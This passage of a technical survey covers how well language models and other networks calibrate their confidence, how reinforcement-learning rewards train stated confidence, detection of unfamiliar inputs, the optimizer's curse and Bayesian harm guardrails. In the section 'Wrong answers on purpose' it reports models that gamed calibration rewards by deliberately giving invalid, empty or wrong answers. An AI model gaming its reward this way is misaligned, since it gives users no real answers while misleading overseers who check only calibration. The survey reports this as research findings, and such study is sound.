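| 20 years (easiest) | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Claude Haiku 3 was an extreme case. Its confidence barely changed as questions got harder, so its overconfidence grew by about as much as its accuracy fell.

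Models that reason before answering had an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for chat models. Their guesses were only slightly more likely to be right, at 54.2% on average against 52.8%. The best possible guesses would have reached 56.8%. The two groups differed almost entirely in their confidence, which averaged 53.5% for reasoning models and 66.5% for chat models. The result may not carry over to other subjects, since the models may have seen the life tables in training and few real questions have such a clear measure of difficulty.

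### Newer models

The 11 models in the LifeEval group, which include GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes models several generations later. Tests of newer models show both overconfidence and underconfidence, and these errors do not always follow the hard-easy pattern.

On the 200 private questions that ffrench-Constant and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, although its Brier score tied for the lowest. One category contained questions that no model could know the answer to, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. On these questions, the stronger models gave 25% confidence, as for a pure guess, but were right far more often than that. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting,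 then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort.

Results on forecasts are mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 300 questions from a prediction market and found them all overconfident. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in the probabilities that models gave for football results, but it averaged the forecasts of seven model versions, which can cancel errors in opposite directions. The models also rated their own confidence separately, and these ratings ranked the forecasts well, with 49.8% correct in the lowest-confidence group and 73.1% in the highest.

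Overconfidence is most striking on questions at the edge of what models can do. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had a model estimate its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The estimates averaged 61.7%, but the model settled only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, while a forecaster who gave 10.3% every time would have scored 0.093.

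The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The 26 conjectures that the model rated at 70% or more included six of the nine that it settled, whereas a random 26 would have included about three. Someone could have used the estimates as they were to choose which problems to try, but not to predict the number of results, because the estimates implied about 54 rather than nine.

Counts of right, wrong and declined answers give a cruder measure of whether a model declines questions it would otherwise get wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two small models from 2025 on short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of them and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. Of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right.

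Progress since then has been mixed. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, for a slightly lower net score. The system card for Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" after a biology exercise in which it overestimated how new small variations on existing work were. This was the judgment of the people who ran the exercise and was not based on a calibration score.

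### Changes of wording and language

Confidence calibrated on one set of prompts can change when a user rephrases the question. Matta and colleagues asked for 1,500 facts in two wordings each and found that the agreement score differed between wordings by 0.163 on average. Part of this difference is sampling noise, since two batches of 16 samples from the same prompt would differ by 0.14 on average if the true score were 0.5, and by less if it were nearer 0 or 1. Smaller models were more sensitive to wording than larger ones.

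Most of the methods in *Calibration Is Not Enough* were robust to rewording, but the test compared only cases where the model's answer kept its meaning. In practice, rewording can change the answer as well as the confidence in it.

Language makes a larger difference. Grimbly tested seven open models on school and university questions that professionals had translated into 16 African languages. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. The models were also less accurate in those languages, and confidence ranks answers less well on hard questions. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy was equal, the AUROC gap almost disappeared. When he instead matched questions by their difficulty in English, most of the gap remained, but so did much of the difference in accuracy. The data therefore cannot show how much of the gap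 comes from weaker confidence and how much from harder questions.

Stated confidence was no way around the problem. It was worse calibrated than token probabilities in the African languages, though not in English.

To keep its error rate in an African language no higher than in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the questions and would have to pass the rest to a person. That figure is optimistic, because Grimbly chose the confidence cut-off using the correct answers. Platt scaling for each language reduced the ECE but left the 7.6% unchanged, because it did not change how the answers ranked by confidence.

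## Training language models to state calibrated confidence

Platt scaling can correct a language model's stated confidence, but it can't improve how that confidence ranks the answers. A developer who wants both improvements has to change the model. Most recent methods do this during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts many problems and receives a numerical reward for each attempt.

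### Why the usual reward teaches guessing

The usual reward for a reasoning model is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average than declining to answer. In a common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, the model attempts each question several times, and the algorithm makes the attempts with above-average rewards more probable. If the model declines to answer in 31 attempts and guesses correctly in one, the algorithm reinforces the guess. The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a wrong answer given with 99% confidence earns the same 0 as one given with 5% confidence.

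Adam Tauman Kalai and his co-authors at OpenAI and Georgia Tech made a related argument about benchmarks in 2025. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between models, so a training method that replaces wrong guesses with refusals can appear to make a model worse. On the short factual questions described earlier, o4-mini got 24% of all questions right and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%, but o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting a point for each wrong answer would give o4-mini a score of −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini a score of −4.

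Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then pays only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which is true exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with an 80% chance gains 0.2 on average and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6.

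### The RLCR reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put the confidence itself into the reward. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

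$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so it rewards the model for stating its true confidence in whatever answer it gives. It is less obvious that training still favors correct answers, because a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

The expected reward shows that this doesn't pay. For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right,

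$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \bigl[(p-q)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (p-q)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the chance that the answer is right, and it is then $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. A deliberately wrong answer has $p = 0$, so its highest expected reward is 0.

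Log loss is also proper, but it fails here. With log loss in place of the Brier score, honest confidence earns

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

An answer with a 50% chance of being correct earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the 0 earned by an answer that is sure to be wrong and reported as such. Any other answer with less than about a 65% chance of being correct also averages below 0.

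| Chance that the answer is right | Usual reward | RLCR, honest confidence | Log loss version, honest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Brier score works because it is bounded and the reward for a right answer is large enough to outweigh it. If a developer doubled the weight on the Brier term, however, a model that reported its confidence honestly would receive an expected reward of $2p^2 - p$, which is negative whenever its chance $p$ of being right is below 50%.

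The theorem describes the best behavior under the reward but doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. The reward also gives a weaker incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the RLCR reward, compared with 0.10 under the usual one. This smaller gain might slow learning on problems that the model rarely solves.

RLCR turns out to be closely related to the penalties that Kalai and his co-authors proposed. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, consider a model that sits the same question under every threshold $t$ and answers whenever its stated confidence is above the threshold. If the exam with threshold $t$ has weight $2(1-t)$, a right answer at confidence $q$ earns a total of

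$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2,$$

and a wrong one earns

$$-\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -q^2.$$

These are exactly the RLCR rewards. Other weights give other safe rewards, some of which penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. Under one reward in the paper, a model whose answer has a 70% chance of being correct loses about 0.13 by stating 90% and 0.05 by stating 50%. Under RLCR, it loses 0.04 in both cases. Honest confidence is best under either reward, but a model that can't learn to be exact should err on the side with the smaller penalty, as models tended to do in the paper's experiments.

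### Wrong answers on purpose

Damani and colleagues tested the weakness of log loss with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and was asked to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. Training with log loss led it to choose the invalid answer almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration (an ECE of 0) but an accuracy of 0. When trained with the Brier score instead, the model predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02.

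This failure did not appear when they used log loss on ordinary questions. The model still tried to answer, and its accuracy was 59.5%, slightly below the 62.1% for RLCR. However, Tan and colleagues found that models trained on practical datasets deliberately answered some questions wrongly when doing so could increase their reward, so one successful training run doesn't show that an unsafe reward is harmless.

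Removing the reward for correct answers is worse. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. An auditor who checked only the model's calibration would have missed this problem.

### Results on questions and mathematics

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Damani and colleagues trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but a third of the questions lacked one of the two necessary paragraphs and another third lacked both, so many could not be answered from the text. The team then tested this version on new HotpotQA questions with both necessary paragraphs present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

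| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other tasks accuracy | Other tasks AUROC | Other tasks ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Usual reward, answer's token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Usual reward and a second model to judge answers | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
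| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. Stating 62% confidence on every answer would have done as well on ECE, so AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, is better evidence. After training with the usual reward, the model nearly always stated a confidence above 90%, and its AUROC was no better than chance. With RLCR, its stated confidence covered the whole range, and its AUROC was 0.69.

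Token probabilities ranked the HotpotQA answers even better, at 0.72. Platt scaling would keep that ranking and correct much of the overconfidence, so a developer who only needs calibrated answers to familiar questions may not need RLCR. RLCR's advantage is clearer on the other tasks, where it ranked answers better than the other methods did and where a developer may have no labelled cases to fit a correction.

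An ECE of 0.21 is still large, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the model could be highly confident in several contradictory answers. Results also varied between tasks. On common-sense questions, every method was right about 90% of the time. The model trained with the usual reward looked well calibrated there only because its confidence, which was just as high on everything else, happened to match that accuracy.

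The mathematics results were more mixed. Training on 15,000 problems with RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged (72.7% against 72.9%). A second model trained to judge the answers also reached an ECE of 0.10 and ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR did about as well when the model was first trained on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. However, this version's accuracy on other tasks was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR, and it often found the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. An extra instruction not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

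### A few favorite numbers

RLCR works less well on some newer models. When Damani and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, its ECE fell only to 0.23 and its AUROC was 0.58. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Before this training, the three reasoning models it examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers to mathematics problems, and were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model states, and a number stated in 1% of attempts at a question will be missing from a set of 32 attempts more than 70% of the time.

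In their own RLCR run on Qwen3-8B, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model shifted between a few high confidence values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. On a harder set of problems, its success rate was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues therefore teach the model to use other numbers before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and that answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem 70% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.85 and its wrong ones 0.35, so the average target is still 0.70. The model trains equally often on every target value. It learns confidence from all the answers but reasoning only from the right ones. Across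 16 benchmarks, this preparation improved calibration and ranking for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, while accuracy stayed similar.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that redesigning the reward cannot fix the problem while the model writes its confidence as text, because training then gets only one reward for each sampled number. Its method instead reads the confidence from the model in a form that calibration training can adjust directly. This gives up the main convenience of stated confidence, which is that anyone who can read the model's output can use it.

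### Rewards based on entropy

The correctness of a single answer is a noisy signal of how much confidence it deserved. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, March 2026) replaces this signal with an estimate from many answers.

1. They sample several answers to each training question, convert them into vectors that represent their meaning, and compute an entropy from how similar the vectors are. If all the answers mean the same thing the entropy is 0, and if they split evenly between two unrelated meanings it is about 0.69.
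2. They use Platt scaling on labelled questions to turn the entropy into a probability $u_{\text{cal}}$ that the answer is wrong.
3. They train the model to state an uncertainty $u$ close to that target, with the reward

$$1 - \max\bigl(0.05,\ |u - u_{\text{cal}}|\bigr).$$

The absolute difference is not a proper score for yes-or-no outcomes, but it is safe here because the target is itself a probability. The answers are fixed before this training, so the model can't raise its reward by answering badly. After training, the model can state its confidence from a single answer, without repeated sampling.

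On trivia questions, training with the entropy reward gave an ECE of 7.2%, compared with 15.7% for a Brier reward and 42.0% for the untrained model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figures were 3.15%, 33.28% and 32.22%, respectively. Training with either reward also made the model much better at ranking its answers, by about the same amount. AUROC on trivia rose from 51.9% to 81.5% with the entropy reward and to 83.4% with the Brier reward. On GSM8K, it rose from 53.8% to 66.7% and 66.9%, respectively.

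The Brier version in this comparison trained only the confidence and had no reward for right answers, so it was not full RLCR. The experiment used just one model, again with 7 billion weights. A weakness of the entropy target is that it is the same for every answer to a question. Like other measures of agreement, it also fails to detect mistakes the model repeats, so training on it can make the model confident in them.

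### Confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, published in October, ask the model for two numbers, its confidence $c_a$ in the answer and its confidence $c_r$ in the reasoning. They start from the RLCR reward and subtract

$$\lambda_{\text{pos}}(c_a - c_r)^2 \ \text{ if the answer is right}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2 \ \text{ if it is wrong}.$$

The first penalty discourages high confidence in an answer when the model has low confidence in the reasoning behind it. The second discourages confidence in reasoning that led to an error. The table gives results for models trained on mathematics and tested on other kinds of questions.

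| Model and reward | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, usual reward | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, usual reward | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |

The gains over RLCR are consistent but modest, and the ranking did not improve for the older model. Part of the lower ECE may come from a general push towards lower confidence, because the reward is no longer proper with both penalties in place. For example, if both weights are 1 and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 0.4 for the answer and 0.2 for the reasoning. This bias helps a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar tasks but would harm one that is already calibrated.

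The paper's ablation on Qwen2.5-7B is consistent with this. Using only the penalty for wrong answers gave an ECE of 0.15, slightly better than the full method, while using only the penalty for right answers gave 0.21, about the same as RLCR. The penalty for right answers did help accuracy, which was 47.5% when that penalty was used alone.

### Whether the written analysis matters

Models trained with RLCR write out their doubts before stating their confidence, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward and remained without this written analysis. Damani and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they told the trained RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on other tasks. When they asked the model trained with the usual reward to write an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46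 to 0.39 on other tasks. These tests don't show what would happen if the RLCR model had never written analyses during training, because practice at writing them may have changed how it judges its answers.

In the second test, they trained separate models as judges to predict from the written output whether an answer was right. Some judges saw RLCR outputs with the analysis but without the stated confidence, and others saw outputs from the model trained with the usual reward. The analysis helped judges with 0.5 or 1.5 billion weights but made no difference to one with 7 billion, which could apparently find the same warning signs in the solution itself.

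The analysis therefore contains useful information, but neither test shows that the model uses it to set its stated confidence. A more direct test would change the analysis, for example by deleting a serious doubt or inserting a false one, and check whether the confidence rises or falls as it should. Until someone has done this for a given model, an auditor should treat the stated confidence and the analysis as separate pieces of evidence.

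### Evidence from larger models

The RLCR, entropy and RL-ARC results above all come from models with 7 or 8 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the 2025 argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how those larger models respond to penalties for wrong answers. They gave 4,326 short factual questions to four models from 2025, and in some runs they included the scoring rule in the question.

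They also tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and declines if they do not. The table gives accuracy when the question stated no rule, and the average score when the question stated a rule equivalent to losing one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, with check | Score under stated rule, one answer | Score under stated rule, with check |
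|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised its score under the stated rule, which supports the argument about benchmarks. Stating the rule also helped by itself. GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the question mentioned the penalty, and would have scored 0.05 under the same penalty if the question had not mentioned it.

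The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%, but a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right. Kalai and colleagues tested finished models, so the results can't show whether training with a reward like RLCR's would remove this overconfidence at that scale.

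## Uncertainty as protection against unfamiliar inputs and harmful actions

Developers fit and test a model's confidence on cases they already have, but some of the worst mistakes come from cases nobody collected. Many researchers hope that uncertainty estimates will also protect against these mistakes. They expect, for example, that a driving system that had never seen a flooded road would become uncertain, slow down and avoid a crash. Their argument assumes that unfamiliar inputs raise a model's uncertainty, that high uncertainty makes the system cautious, and that caution prevents harm, but each assumption can fail even when the others hold.

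### Calibration under distribution shift

If a model's confidence always fell as much as its accuracy when the inputs changed, users could rely on that confidence for any input. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this on images, text and advertising data. They damaged test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each, which gave 80 damaged versions of each test set. The table gives the ECE over these versions. A quarter of the versions had an ECE above the upper quartile.

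| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration got worse with every method as the damage increased. Ensembles performed best on images, and most of their benefit came from the first five networks. Temperature scaling helped on images, but on the advertising data it raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

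Those networks were from 2019, and some newer ones behave differently. A shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, which worsens the calibration of an overconfident model but can improve that of an underconfident one. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, Hekler and colleagues found that the ECE of three recent models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

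The improvement comes from two errors that partly cancel. The model is underconfident before the shift, and the shift then lowers its accuracy more than its confidence. For example, if confidence falls from 77% to 68% and accuracy from 86% to 70%, the gap between them shrinks from 9 points to 2. Correcting the underconfidence beforehand removes this offset. For one recent model, EVA, temperature scaling left the expected calibration error (ECE) on the most heavily damaged images 0.034 higher than it was without correction.

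Damaged images are artificial, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues studied real shifts, such as a new scanner or a different tissue stain, in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025). They trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks. The best results came from ensembles built from large pretrained networks, with each member's temperature fitted separately before averaging.

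Adding unrelated texture images to a single model's calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images, helped even when the task was reading mammograms. The textures have no correct label, so they probably work by lowering the model's confidence on all inputs. That would explain why they sometimes made calibration much worse on familiar images.

Two studies from 2026 had similar results. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images. One model had an ECE of 0.400 on cloudy images, and temperature scaling fitted on clear images did not reduce it (0.403). *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested corrections for language models. One variant was well calibrated on familiar questions but did worse than raw token probabilities on other mathematics problems.

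*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) describes a training method with a lower ECE than most other methods at every level of image damage. Such methods reduce calibration error, but users still can't know how large it will be after a shift that nobody has tested.

### Why networks can be certain far from their training data

Uncertainty protects against unfamiliar inputs only if it is high wherever the model has no data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that a common type of network is almost always highly confident far from its training data. Its units, called ReLUs, pass on positive values unchanged and turn negative values into zero, so the whole network consists of linear pieces.

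An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually stays on one linear piece of the network, where the logits change in proportion to the distance. If the gap between two logits grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the network's confidence is 0.73 at a distance of 2 and 0.99995 at a distance of 20, even if all its training data lie within a distance of 2.

Far from the training data, an ensemble helps only if its members predict different classes. If they all predict the same class, each is nearly certain, so the ensemble's overall uncertainty and the disagreement among its members are both close to zero. Dropout has the same weakness, because a network with some units switched off is still piecewise linear.

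Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, demonstrated this with two classes of points on a plane, mostly within 30 units of a center. They then tested models on points 700 to 1,000 units away. Ensembles and dropout networks gave one class a probability of about 1, nearly always with an uncertainty of about zero. A Gaussian process gave each class a probability of about 0.5, with high uncertainty.

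All the methods were fairly well calibrated near the center, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference. In one of the two datasets, points at such distances almost certainly belong to the other class under the formula that generated them, so the networks were confidently wrong there.

Distance-aware methods make uncertainty depend on how far an input is from the training data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced a popular one, SNGP, which limits the weights in the hidden layers so that different inputs stay apart inside the network, and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. SNGP needs only one run per input and little extra computation.

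The follow-up, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), argues that an input's distance from the training data matters as much as its distance from the boundary between classes. An X-ray can be familiar but ambiguous, or it can be unlike any in the training data and still lie far from any boundary.

In the satellite tests, a Gaussian-process output roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers a simpler remedy. It adds an extra class that dominates the others far from the training data, so confidence in the real classes cannot approach 1 there.

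### Why no detector catches every shift

These remedies work only if the network represents an unfamiliar input as distant from its training data, but training produces only the features that help separate the known classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. Because training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, a standard measure of distance between internal features separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

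Low confidence is a poor sign that an input is unfamiliar, because it reflects doubt about which known label fits. Confidence can be low for a familiar kind of photograph that shows two objects, and high for a strange one that closely matches a known class. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with a cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar images, and on average it also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

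The usual methods for making models uncertain about unfamiliar inputs have limits. As training data accumulate, the uncertainty over a Bayesian model's weights shrinks, which lowers its epistemic uncertainty even for kinds of input absent from the training data. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of outliers improved detection on most tests, but it cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

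The detection of unfamiliar inputs also has a general limit. Suppose familiar inputs are single numbers centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how well two detectors recognize three kinds of unfamiliar input.

| Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC if high numbers are suspicious | AUROC if distance from 0 is suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Centered on 2, same spread | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Centered on −2, same spread | 0.08 | 0.86 |
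| Centered on 0, a tenth of the spread | 0.50 | 0.06 |

The best detector depends on where the unfamiliar inputs come from, which nobody knows in advance. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves that detection cannot be learned under certain conditions, but adds that some of these conditions may not hold in practice. According to *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), perfect detection is impossible in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, but a detector can learn the task if a minimum distance always separates them.

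Some shifts do not change the inputs. If a new strain of a disease looks the same on X-rays but needs a different treatment, a detector that uses only X-rays cannot detect the change.

### From uncertainty to caution

A system also needs a rule for when to be cautious, and when the events it must catch are rare, any such rule tends to raise many false alarms for each one it catches. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the cut-off accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 60% of unfamiliar ones. The system flags 495 familiar inputs and 40 unfamiliar ones, so reviewers get about twelve false alarms for each unfamiliar input they catch, and 60 unfamiliar inputs still pass. A stricter cut-off would catch more of those 60 but raise more false alarms.

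Users don't always want a model to refuse unfamiliar inputs, either. Li and colleagues point out that a hospital with a new scanner would usually prefer a model that keeps working to one that rejects every scan as unfamiliar.

### The optimizer's curse

A planner that compares many actions and takes the one with the highest score also tends to choose actions whose value the model has overestimated. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and a model independently estimates each at 8 or 12 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 12 three times out of four, so the chosen action has an average estimate of 11. With ten such actions, the highest estimate is almost always 12, which is 2 more than the chosen action is worth.

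*Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with introducing this effect, the optimizer's curse, in 2006. It follows from a general inequality, which *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) applies to decisions based on data. For estimates $\hat v_1, \hat v_2, \dots$,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_i \hat v_i\bigr] \ \ge\ \max_i \mathbb{E}[\hat v_i].$$

If all the estimates are equally noisy, the action with the highest estimate is still the best choice on the available information, and the curse only inflates its estimated value. The choice itself gets worse when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the model correctly estimates the value of a familiar action as 10, while an unfamiliar action has a true value of 8 but is estimated at 4 or 12 with equal probability. The planner takes the unfamiliar action half the time and loses 2 each time it does.

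Good uncertainty estimates can help a planner discount unfamiliar actions whose estimated benefits are noisy, but ordinary calibration is not enough. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove that the predicted benefits of chosen actions can be inflated even when the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated. Of 55 papers they sampled on data-driven decisions, 53 relied on an evaluation method with this flaw.

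Calibration describes an average over typical cases, so a calibrated model can still underestimate the risk of the unusual actions a planner picks. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 actions a 1% risk of harm. For 990 of them the true risk is 0.5%, and for the other ten it is 50%. About ten of the 1,000 actions would cause harm if all were taken, which matches the 1% estimate, so the model is calibrated. But if the ten dangerous actions look best for the planner's goal, the planner will choose one of them, and that action has a 50% risk of harm.

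The more actions a planner considers, the more likely it is that one of them falls into such a blind spot. If one action in 10,000 does, a set of ten random candidates will include such an action about 0.1% of the time, and a set of 100,000 almost always will. A search guided by the score can find one much sooner than random sampling.

The uncertainty estimate may fail on the same inputs as the prediction. One network often produces both, so a misleading feature can raise both an action's predicted value and the confidence in that prediction. A separate estimator makes shared errors less likely. But if the planner's score penalizes uncertainty, the search will also favor actions whose uncertainty the estimator understates. Sampling from ordinary actions instead of searching for the best one reduces this effect, but it gives up some unusual actions that are better.

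### A bound on the probability of harm

Caution prevents harm only if the system does not underestimate the risk of the actions it allows. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines when a guardrail could guarantee this. The guardrail checks each action an agent proposes and rejects it if the estimated probability of harm is above a limit. It estimates this probability from a posterior over many theories of how the world works, which include the unknown true theory.

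| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 |

Averaging over this posterior gives a 10% probability of harm, which is far too low if C is true. Using the most pessimistic theory would avoid that error, but then even a far-fetched theory could be enough to block an action. The paper's first rule selects a cautious but still plausible theory, the one with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability. Here that is C, so the rule uses C's estimate of 80%.

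The first theorem applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution (i.i.d.). Write $\tau^*$ for the true theory, $\tilde\tau$ for the cautious one, $x$ for the action and its circumstances, and $D$ for the data. If the true theory is in a countable list of distinct theories and its prior is above zero, then after enough observations

$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*, D) \ \le\ \Pr(\text{harm} \mid x, \tilde\tau, D).$$

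The proof relies on the true theory having the highest posterior once there is enough data. A theory with a lower posterior can then match or exceed the true theory's product of posterior and harm probability only if its harm probability is higher. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, so a user can't know when the protection begins.

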